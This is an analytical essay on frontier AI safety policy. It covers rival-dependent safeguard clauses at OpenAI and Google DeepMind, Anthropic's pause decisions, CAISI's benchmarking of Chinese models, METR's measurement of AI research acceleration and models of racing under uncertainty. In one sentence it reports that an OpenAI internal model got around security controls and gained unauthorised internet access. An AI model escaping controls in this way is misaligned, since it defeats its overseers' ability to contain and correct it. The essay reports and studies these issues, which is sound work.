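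OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept the older structure, in which safeguards are the default and a rival's behaviour can justify lowering them. OpenAI won't deploy a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For "Critical" capability, the higher level, it also requires safeguards during development. Section 4.3 allows OpenAI to adjust these requirements if another frontier developer develops or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards.

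OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, which means establishing what the rival's system can do and how well the rival protects it. This is most practical when the model's weights are public, because OpenAI can download the model, remove its refusals and run the same tests it uses on its own models. If the rival offers its model only through an online service, OpenAI can try to get around the refusals, but it can't inspect the rival's monitoring of users or its protection against theft. If the rival uses the model only internally, OpenAI would probably need a leak or the rival's cooperation.

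Even then, OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it assesses that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and publicly acknowledges the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

Staying more protective than a rival is easy if the rival has no safeguards. Several companies with the same clause could all keep safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer without breaking it. The condition on overall risk is the main constraint, and it should rule out most uses of the clause when the danger is accidents, because each new developer adds its own risk. But OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee provides oversight.

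Rivals' behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions without section 4.3. When the advisory group decides whether safeguards for an ordinary deployment are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments". It judges this from models that other companies have deployed and any public evidence of their safeguards. The framework doesn't apply section 4.3's conditions to this step or require rigorous confirmation. A dangerous model from a competitor could therefore make a given set of safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its standards.

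In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing it that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made a looser reservation in the February 2025 version of its framework. It described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do much less for society if only some developers adopted them. It warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This might make sense for security against theft, since locking up one company's model achieves little if a thief can easily steal an equally dangerous one from another company. But the passage has no equivalent of OpenAI's "rigorously confirm"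 or of its duty to stay more protective than the rival.

### How rivals respond

Under the collective-action argument, a company has to adapt to its rivals' behaviour, but Anthropic's wider strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", depends on Anthropic being able to change that behaviour. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become much more interested in those practices. He also concedes that the strategy works best when Anthropic leads the field, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

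Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one toward better safety and one toward superintelligence, and drawing others into both. He doesn't think this is a good trade, because he considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still pull others upward.

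If rivals copy Anthropic when it leads, a pause might also influence them somewhat, and q in the earlier calculation isn't zero. Anthropic can answer that companies will copy a popular safety practice much more readily than a pause, because the practice helps them recruit while a pause sets them back by months. This argument seems right, and it supports conditional promises for long pauses, but it is a weaker excuse for avoiding short ones.

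Anthropic's recent proposals suggest that it will accept a delay four to six times as long if its competitors have to accept it too. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Amodei wants a mandatory waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any company uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Acting alone, Anthropic will try 14 days.

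A short delay may also hurt a developer less than the argument implies. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and Nolan reports that the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. Investors clearly didn't treat the delay as a disaster, though they may have been reacting to other news, and one morning's share price is weak evidence about a race lasting years.

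### Whether anyone has used the clauses

No company is publicly known to have invoked one of these clauses, either to lower its safeguards because of a rival or to delay because it was ahead. The lack of an announcement from OpenAI is useful evidence that it hasn't, since section 4.3 requires one. Anthropic's policy doesn't require the company to announce entering the lead scenario.

OpenAI had an obvious opportunity to invoke section 4.3 in August, when it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was developing. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was tightening security, monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and pausing internal activities that didn't yet meet the stricter requirements. It didn't mention section 4.3 or competitors' safeguards. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training,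 urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised internet access.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have needed a marginal-risk argument for automated research in its August risk report either, because it judged the risk low in absolute terms. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), although it thought the company's models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by July.

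The six-week delay in November looks more like a use of the lead scenario. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met its threshold for automated research, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In its document on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company said with some uncertainty that this model hadn't met the threshold. If the expected models are imminent, the first half of the lead scenario is satisfied.

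The second half, clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, probably isn't met. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with such a small lead would struggle to find that evidence. Amodei explains the delay as a proactive decision to improve security and alignment, and the passage doesn't refer to Appendix A.

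Anthropic could delay without relying on the appendix. In notes on its April update, Anthropic (2026) made explicit that it may pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. It has used that freedom for releases as well as training. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports that, according to Amodei, the company recently held back new models from general release because its systems for detecting misuse weren't good enough.

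So the 2026 delays are evidence that leading companies will sometimes slow down without any assurance about their rivals. They are weaker evidence than a kept promise would be, because the companies chose when to delay and for how long. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders would need the company's internal schedule to rule that out.

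## Can developers tell where they stand?

In 2026, outside testers checked how well developers knew their position relative to rivals and to a fixed capability threshold. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, measured how far Chinese models were behind the leaders, and METR examined whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for automated AI research.

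### How far behind was DeepSeek?

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it. By DeepSeek's own published results, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI ran V4 on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to this set in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4 did badly. Two of the nine use questions that developers are unlikely to have trained on. One is PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. The other is a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outside parties may have seen.

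To put all the models on one scale, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. Examiners use it to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fitted model abilities and task difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each of the five subject areas equal weight. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's published scale, a 200-point lead roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1260. On a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, V4 would succeed about 24% of the time.

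The individual scores show where that difference comes from.

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting software tools | 44% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 74% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% |
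| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 74% | 72% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 94% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% |

V4 is 14 to 17 percentage points behind on the first three benchmarks, none of which DeepSeek had included in its technical report. On the other six, it is between five points behind and five ahead. Someone who saw only those six would reasonably conclude that the two models were about equal.

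DeepSeek could therefore have reached its flattering estimate without publishing any false numbers. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score when checking its own evaluation set-up.

By either estimate, V4 would count as a frontier model under a 12-month definition like the Frontier Model Forum's. If a law set the cutoff at six months, V4 would qualify by DeepSeek's figures but not by CAISI's.

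### Weak points in CAISI's estimate

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and American officials may like to hear that American companies are well ahead. Fixing the benchmarks in advance is a good but incomplete answer to the charge that CAISI chose tests to suit the result, because CAISI developed two of the three benchmarks on which V4 did worst, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench.

The equal weighting of subjects also matters a lot. Abstract reasoning and hacking have only one benchmark each among the nine, so each of those benchmarks counts for a fifth of the total. PortBench is one of two in software engineering, so it counts for a tenth. V4 did badly on these three benchmarks, which together make up half the total. A regulator worried about hacking might want them to count for even more, while a company selling a mathematics tutor would hardly care about them.

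Some of the scores are also rough. CAISI estimated V4's hacking result from a subset of the challenges. It ran every model with the same simple agent software and a fixed token budget, which is fair but may understate the ability of a model that works better with other tools. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for similar reasons.

Statistical error is a minor problem by comparison. If V4's score is a fair stand-in for GPT-5's, the best American score rose by about 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error for V4, 28 points either way, equals slightly less than a month of progress. The choice of benchmarks could easily change the estimate by more than that, but only a strange selection would reduce it from eight months to two while keeping any of the three difficult tests.

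### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking

A similar gap appeared in June, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI agreed in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

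CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. In hacking, it was closer to the frontier, with abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had published no hacking results, so it had given no public self-assessment in the area where GLM-5.2 was closest to the frontier and where safety rules are especially likely to apply.

A change of tests may explain part of Chinese developers' apparent progress between April and June, when their lag seemed to fall from eight months to six. On the benchmarks used for both models, GLM-5.2 scored almost the same as V4, except on the hacking challenges, where it led by about seven points. CAISI had also dropped abstract reasoning, on which V4 had done especially badly, from its July analysis. A developer therefore couldn't use these figures to work out its lag to within two months.

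CAISI (2025) had found a similar pattern in Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. Kimi scored 89.3 on a test of general knowledge, against 89.8 for GPT-5, and slightly beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it scored 40.0, against 73.5 for GPT-5. CAISI didn't estimate a lag in months or compare its results with Moonshot's own claims. The results are therefore evidence that a model's apparent standing depends on the benchmark, but not that Moonshot misjudged its position.

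### Where the errors come from

One possible cause is that test questions leak into training data and inflate scores on public benchmarks. A developer may not know this has happened, because the training data runs to trillions of tokens, too many for anyone to read. V4 and GLM-5.2 did poorly on PortBench, a private benchmark, as one would expect if leakage had inflated their public scores.

But leakage can't be the whole explanation, because V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive, which is a public benchmark. In the three hard tests, a model has to work through a long practical task or deal with an unfamiliar puzzle. This takes different skills from answering the science and mathematics questions, and V4 may be worse at them. CAISI's results don't separate the two causes, and DeepSeek would have to search its training data to do so.

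A model's score also depends on how much effort testers put into drawing out its ability. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5% to 10% lower. Developers know more of these techniques for their own models than for their rivals'. A developer that uses them on its own model but tests other companies' models on default settings will unintentionally overestimate its relative position.

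Safeguards also make rivals' models look weaker than they are. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it compared the model with versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had some safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. Ordinary customers can't buy those versions. A Chinese developer that tried to measure the hacking ability of the leading American models through their public services would get some refusals and might count them as failures. A public authority is therefore better placed to make this comparison than even the most careful developer.

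Public data can still reveal broad changes in position. The Epoch Capabilities Index, designed by Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. A pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, used it to track each company separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, which took it past its competitors. Anthropic's rate did the same only in late 2025, after which it caught up and took the lead. A company that had measured its distance from OpenAI in early 2025 would have needed to measure its distance from Anthropic a year later.

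Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that progress may have been slower on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Epoch AI also has few benchmarks that suit both old and new models. So the index is better at ranking companies on programming and mathematics than on, say, the judgment needed to run a research project.

### Models that rivals cannot see

CAISI compared V4 with the best released American models, but Anthropic, for one, was using better models internally. In August, it revealed that it had trained two successors to Claude Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2. Staff used Model 2 heavily to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release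 the model.

A rival that overlooked Model 2 would misjudge the frontier more on some measures than on others. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, or by his estimate about a month of progress. However, on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suspects that Anthropic chose not to train Model 2 in a wide range of general skills because it was meant for internal work. A competitor might therefore be a month behind in general ability but much further behind in the ability that speeds up research.

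Anthropic's August report disclosed an unusual amount, but it described the company's models as of July 15 and appeared a month later. Under Anthropic's policy, these reports come out every three to six months. If the company concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than the models already analysed, it has 30 days to publish a separate analysis. Rivals then get a description and some scores, but they can't test the models themselves.

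Unreleased models also affect estimates of how fast the frontier is moving. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise the old rate of progress. The internal models rule out that interpretation. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the old rate. A competitor planning for next spring's frontier would be using the lower figure, or assuming no speed-up at all.

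Model 2 does not affect who is a frontier developer under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, which counts only widely deployed models. Under the Seoul commitments, it could change a rival's status without the rival knowing.

### Anthropic's moving threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research does not depend on rivals, because it compares the company's progress with its own past. Even with all its internal data, Anthropic has had great trouble defining the threshold and measuring how close it is to crossing it.

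The company added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025, and reworded it again in April and July 2026. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the current version, doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as the old rate would bring in two. The old rate is the fastest the company sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly to the research. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each tripled every year at the old rate, for a ninefold yearly gain, the new yearly gain would have to be about 81-fold.

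The July change dealt with the case where progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, but the tools brought it back to that rate. AI has then doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but a chart of progress would show no acceleration. Anthropic decided that this doesn't count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement.

That is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose. It also took effect on July 8, one week before the date the August risk report covers. Mowshowitz considers the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. He still expects that if a leading company technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, it will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event.

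#### From February to August

Anthropic concluded in its February report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report didn't adequately support it. Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

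METR agreed because it had other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. Most readers of the February report had less evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report "relies substantially on non-public evidence", including private test suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Anthropic publicly reported that the rate of progress had not yet doubled by August, but SiliconANGLE quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than before, because the models had become too capable for its best internal tests to measure well.

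*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August report with a private version that METR had access to. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

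METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. That figure is consistent with "less than two", but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and so judged that the August report understated the acceleration. Readers who learn that a company is below its threshold will assume it is well below unless the company says otherwise.

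#### METR's measurement in November

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that, on clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's models were getting better at roughly double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

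Anterola and colleagues' method for judging such a threshold has three steps: measure progress, establish a baseline trend, and decide whether new models break that trend. METR's work shows how much people can disagree at each step.

The measure of progress was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which has risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

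The baseline is also uncertain, because Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make any later speed-up look larger. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Anthropic's threshold also requires that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, so a break in the trend is not enough. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning that OpenAI had got a year earlier. Nobody attributed OpenAI's 2024 doubling to automated research, because AI agents weren't good enough at the time.

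Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, on the grounds that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

In this model, progress doubles if research labour grows about 3.5-fold with no extra compute, or if labour and compute both double, so either could produce the same point on a chart of progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out a contribution from compute used for experiments.

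A developer can learn very little from staff impressions about how much AI speeds up its overall progress. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the figure is quite consistent with a doubling of overall progress. If labour and experiments matter equally, finding better methods two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour, and more as the easy discoveries run out. A company whose staff honestly reported a 12-fold speedup could therefore still be unsure whether its overall progress was more or less than twice as fast.

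#### From "may imminently meet" to met

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Anthropic's November 10 statement that it had met the threshold relied on expected progress, but its policy doesn't specify how far ahead to look. On a literal reading, even a company that expects a doubling in two years, rather than next month, has met the threshold. In August, Anthropic had an indicator at 1.97 and thought it plausible that it was already above 2, so it is hard to see why the company didn't expect a doubling soon. The best defence is that Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, and that a leading indicator isn't the same as overall progress.

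METR's assessment came out five days before the November statement, so outside scrutiny may have influenced Anthropic. But by then Anthropic also had new models and three more months of data, which could have changed its mind on their own.

Measurement is unlikely to become easier. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR researchers report from tests of public models that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. When a model solves nearly every task in a test, the test can't show how much better the next model is. The developers closest to a threshold of this kind will therefore often have the least useful tests.

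### Mistake or self-interest?

DeepSeek's figures made it look closer to the frontier than CAISI found. That could have suited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that wants customers to believe its cheap model matches the expensive ones. Anthropic's public statement in August made it look further from its threshold than METR thought fair. This could have suited Anthropic, because crossing the threshold makes outside review compulsory whenever it publishes a heavily redacted risk report.

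The error was convenient, but it could still have been honest, and there is good evidence that it was easy to make. METR had no obvious reason to play down the acceleration, yet Mowshowitz notes that its team hadn't expected a substantial one. Ryan Greenblatt, an independent-minded forecaster whose model Tadepalli borrows, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's estimate of "not yet by a factor of 2" was closer to METR's eventual answer than those forecasts were.

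The private report is even better evidence, because it records what Anthropic believed when it made its public statement. The statement wasn't a lie, since the report's central estimate was below two. But Anthropic knew that the true figure might well be above two and left that out of the statement. This selective reporting of an uncertain result falls between the honest mistake and the false report. Anthropic also gave METR the document that revealed the omission, which a company intent on deception would have been unlikely to do.

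Outsiders still can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify. METR also has potential conflicts of interest. One member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and METR notes that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions.

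CAISI has compared its own results with the claims of two Chinese developers, which is far too small a sample to show whether self-interest skews developers' views of their own position. Even in a larger sample, errors that mostly flattered the developers would be weaker evidence of self-interest than they seem, because honest errors can lean the same way. Developers tend to measure the abilities they have worked on. A company that spends a year improving its model at mathematics will check its mathematics scores most often, and will get a flattering picture of its position without intending to.

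DeepSeek's unpublished test results would help show whether it knew how far behind it was. If it ran V4 on hacking tests, saw that it was far behind and left the results out, its report was selective in the same way as Anthropic's sentence. If it never ran those tests, it may have sincerely believed that it was two months behind. CAISI could download the model and find the gap, but it can't tell from the weights which tests DeepSeek ran.

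## What a wrong self-assessment does under each kind of rule

A mistaken self-assessment changes a developer's status only if it moves the developer across the rule's cutoff. DeepSeek's would do so under a six-month rule but not under a 12-month one. Such a change is much more likely under some rules than others.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A developer is truly 10 months behind the leader, and a relative rule covers anyone within 12 months, so the developer is inside the rule with two months to spare. To find that out, it has to estimate how advanced its own model is and how advanced the leader's is. Its error about itself has a standard deviation of 2 months, meaning that about two-thirds of such errors are smaller than that. Its error about the leader has a standard deviation of 4 months, because it knows less about a rival. Suppose that both errors follow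 a bell curve, lean neither way and are independent of each other. The standard deviation of the estimated gap is then

√(2² + 4²) = √20 ≈ 4.5 months.

The developer wrongly excludes itself if the combined error makes 10 months look like more than 12. Two months is about 0.45 standard deviations, and errors above that occur about 33% of the time.

If the rule instead uses a fixed threshold, which the developer clears by the same two months of progress, its error about the leader no longer matters. Two months is now one standard deviation of its remaining error, so the developer wrongly excludes itself only about 16% of the time.

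The advantage of the fixed threshold grows as the developer moves further inside the line. A developer with four months to spare would wrongly exclude itself 19% of the time under the relative rule and 2% of the time under the fixed threshold. A developer exactly on the line would exclude itself 50% of the time under either rule. By the same calculation, a developer outside the line, truly 14 months behind, would wrongly include itself 33% of the time under the relative rule.

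The difference is probably larger than in the example if compute is the measure. If the compute used in large training runs grows fourfold a year, it grows about 26% in two months. A company can usually count its own operations more accurately than that once it has decided what to count. Epoch AI's average error in estimating other companies' compute is a factor of 2.2, which is nearly seven months of growth at that rate.

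Real errors may also be biased in one direction. Suppose a developer overestimates its position by six months on average, which is the difference between DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates of DeepSeek's lag. If the developer is truly 10 months behind, it now wrongly excludes itself only 4% of the time. But if it is 16 months behind, it includes itself two times out of three.

A leader's unreleased models also make other developers overestimate their position and take on duties they could have avoided. Suppose the developer in the example is 10 months behind the leader's best *released* model, and the leader has an unreleased model three months ahead of that one. If the rule counts internal models, the developer is 13 months behind and the rule doesn't cover it. But it can only compare itself with the released model, so it includes itself 67% of the time. If it knew about the unreleased model,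 that would fall to 41%.

A developer that tries to correct for secret models can make the opposite mistake by overcorrecting. For example, a developer might be seven months behind the released model and 10 months behind the hidden one. If it allows six months for secret progress instead of the actual three, it estimates on average that it is 13 months behind, and it wrongly excludes itself 59% of the time.

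### What each mistake costs

| Rule | The developer thinks it is further ahead than it is | The developer thinks it is further behind than it is |
|---|---|---|
| Relative definition | It does testing and reporting meant for stronger developers, and may release later than it had to | It skips the tests and may release a dangerous ability that it never looked for |
| Fixed threshold | It does the same unnecessary work, but only if it mismeasures its own model | It skips the same tests, but an inspector could find the mistake in its records |
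| Commitment to delay while in the lead | It delays although a rival is level or ahead, and may lose ground | It carries on at full speed although it had time to make its model safer |

Under the first two rules, a developer that overestimates itself mostly hurts itself. The public loses little if a harmless model gets an extra round of tests, so a lawmaker can reasonably prefer overestimation to underestimation. That reasoning is weaker for a commitment to delay while in the lead. If a company delays because it wrongly believes it is ahead, and a careless rival takes the lead, the delay may make everyone less safe.

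Underestimating also has a different effect under a lead commitment. The company may have tested its model well and know exactly what the model can do, but it loses several months that it could have spent on safeguards without any rival overtaking it.

A relative assessment can become wrong without any new error by the developer. Suppose Anthropic is the leader and its six-week delay sets its progress back by the full six weeks. A developer that was 13 months behind, and so correctly outside a 12-month rule, would then be about eleven and a half months behind, and the rule would cover it. The developer couldn't know in advance how long the effect would last because, as Johnson reports, Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

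A fixed threshold doesn't have this problem, but accurate self-assessment can't correct a threshold that misses capable models such as Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

### Who bears the doubt

In the example, the developer follows its best estimate, even if that estimate is barely better than a coin toss. Laws and company policies often set a default instead, which applies unless somebody proves otherwise. This default can matter more than the choice between a relative and a fixed rule.

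If proof means 95% confidence, the relative rule requires a margin of 1.645 × 4.5, or about 7.4 months. If the rule presumes that a developer is covered, the developer escapes only by estimating that it is more than 19.4 months behind. If the rule instead requires proof that a developer is covered, it applies only when the estimated gap is below 4.6 months. For the same developer, two months inside the line, the chance of wrongly escaping is as follows.

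| When the duties apply | Relative rule | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unless the developer is 95% sure it is outside | 2% | Under 1% |
| If its best estimate puts it inside | 33% | 16% |
| Only if it is 95% sure it is inside | 88% | 74% |

Switching from a relative rule to a fixed threshold halves the error in the middle row. Switching the default to a presumption of coverage raises the chance that this developer has to comply from 2% to 88%. A relative rule with that presumption therefore covers this developer far more reliably than a fixed threshold without it. But a developer truly 14 months behind, which the relative rule isn't meant to cover, would have to comply 88% of the time.

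Anthropic's promise to delay while it leads works like the bottom row, because it requires "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. The policy doesn't set a percentage for "clear evidence". If it means 95% confidence, and Anthropic's uncertainty about its lead is also 4.5 months, Anthropic's estimated lead would have to be 7.4 months longer than whatever counts as significant. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so on these numbers the duty would almost never apply, even if Anthropic were ahead. Better information that cut the uncertainty to one month would reduce the required margin to 1.6 months.

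Anthropic has used the opposite default for its own capability thresholds. From October 2024, according to its policy's change log, it required "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds", so an inconclusive test counted against the model. The 2023 version had gone further and set a sixfold buffer. Anthropic replaced that buffer with more general requirements in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. That assessment of the science is fair, but greater uncertainty is normally a reason for a larger buffer.

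The EU's AI Act also puts the burden of proof on the developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that it is up to a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to rebut the presumption.

This arrangement handles the larger of the two errors in the example well. A provider needs only its own compute figure to know that the presumption applies, and facts about rivals matter mainly if it wants to contest the presumption. A provider that doesn't know those facts therefore tends to stay covered, whereas under Anthropic's lead clause the same ignorance would exempt it. Below 10^25 there is no presumption, and the provider again gets the benefit of the doubt.

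#### Borrowing from factory inspection

Manufacturers have a similar problem when they measure parts with imperfect gauges. A measurement guide from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2012) explains how to set acceptance limits that balance the "consumer's risk" of accepting a bad item against the "producer's risk" of rejecting a good one. For instance, if a bad part would be dangerous, the factory can reject parts that measure just inside the specification.

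For frontier rules, the public is the consumer and the developer is the producer. Suppose that failing to test a covered model harms society nine times as much as testing one unnecessarily. A developer would then be sensible to comply unless the chance that the rule covers it is below 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. If the developer has no prior reason to expect one position more than another, this policy adds a margin of 5.7 months to the relative rule and 2.6 months to the fixed threshold.

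With these margins, the developer from the example wrongly escapes the relative rule 4% of the time and the fixed one 1% of the time. But a developer that is actually three months outside the line would have to comply 73% of the time under the relative rule and 41% under the fixed one. A cautious default can make up for most of a relative rule's inaccuracy, but it also burdens developers that the rule was never meant to cover.

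### When more knowledge makes a race more dangerous

If every developer published its position, the better information about rivals would reduce all of these errors, but it might also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which teams can go faster by neglecting safety, and finds that the danger can rise when teams know more about who is ahead.

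Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

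Armstrong and colleagues work out what each team would choose, given that the others are choosing in the same way, under three conditions.

If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each has a 1 in n chance of winning. A team that reduces its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1 in n cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = µ ÷ (e × n), or at complete safety if that value is above 1.

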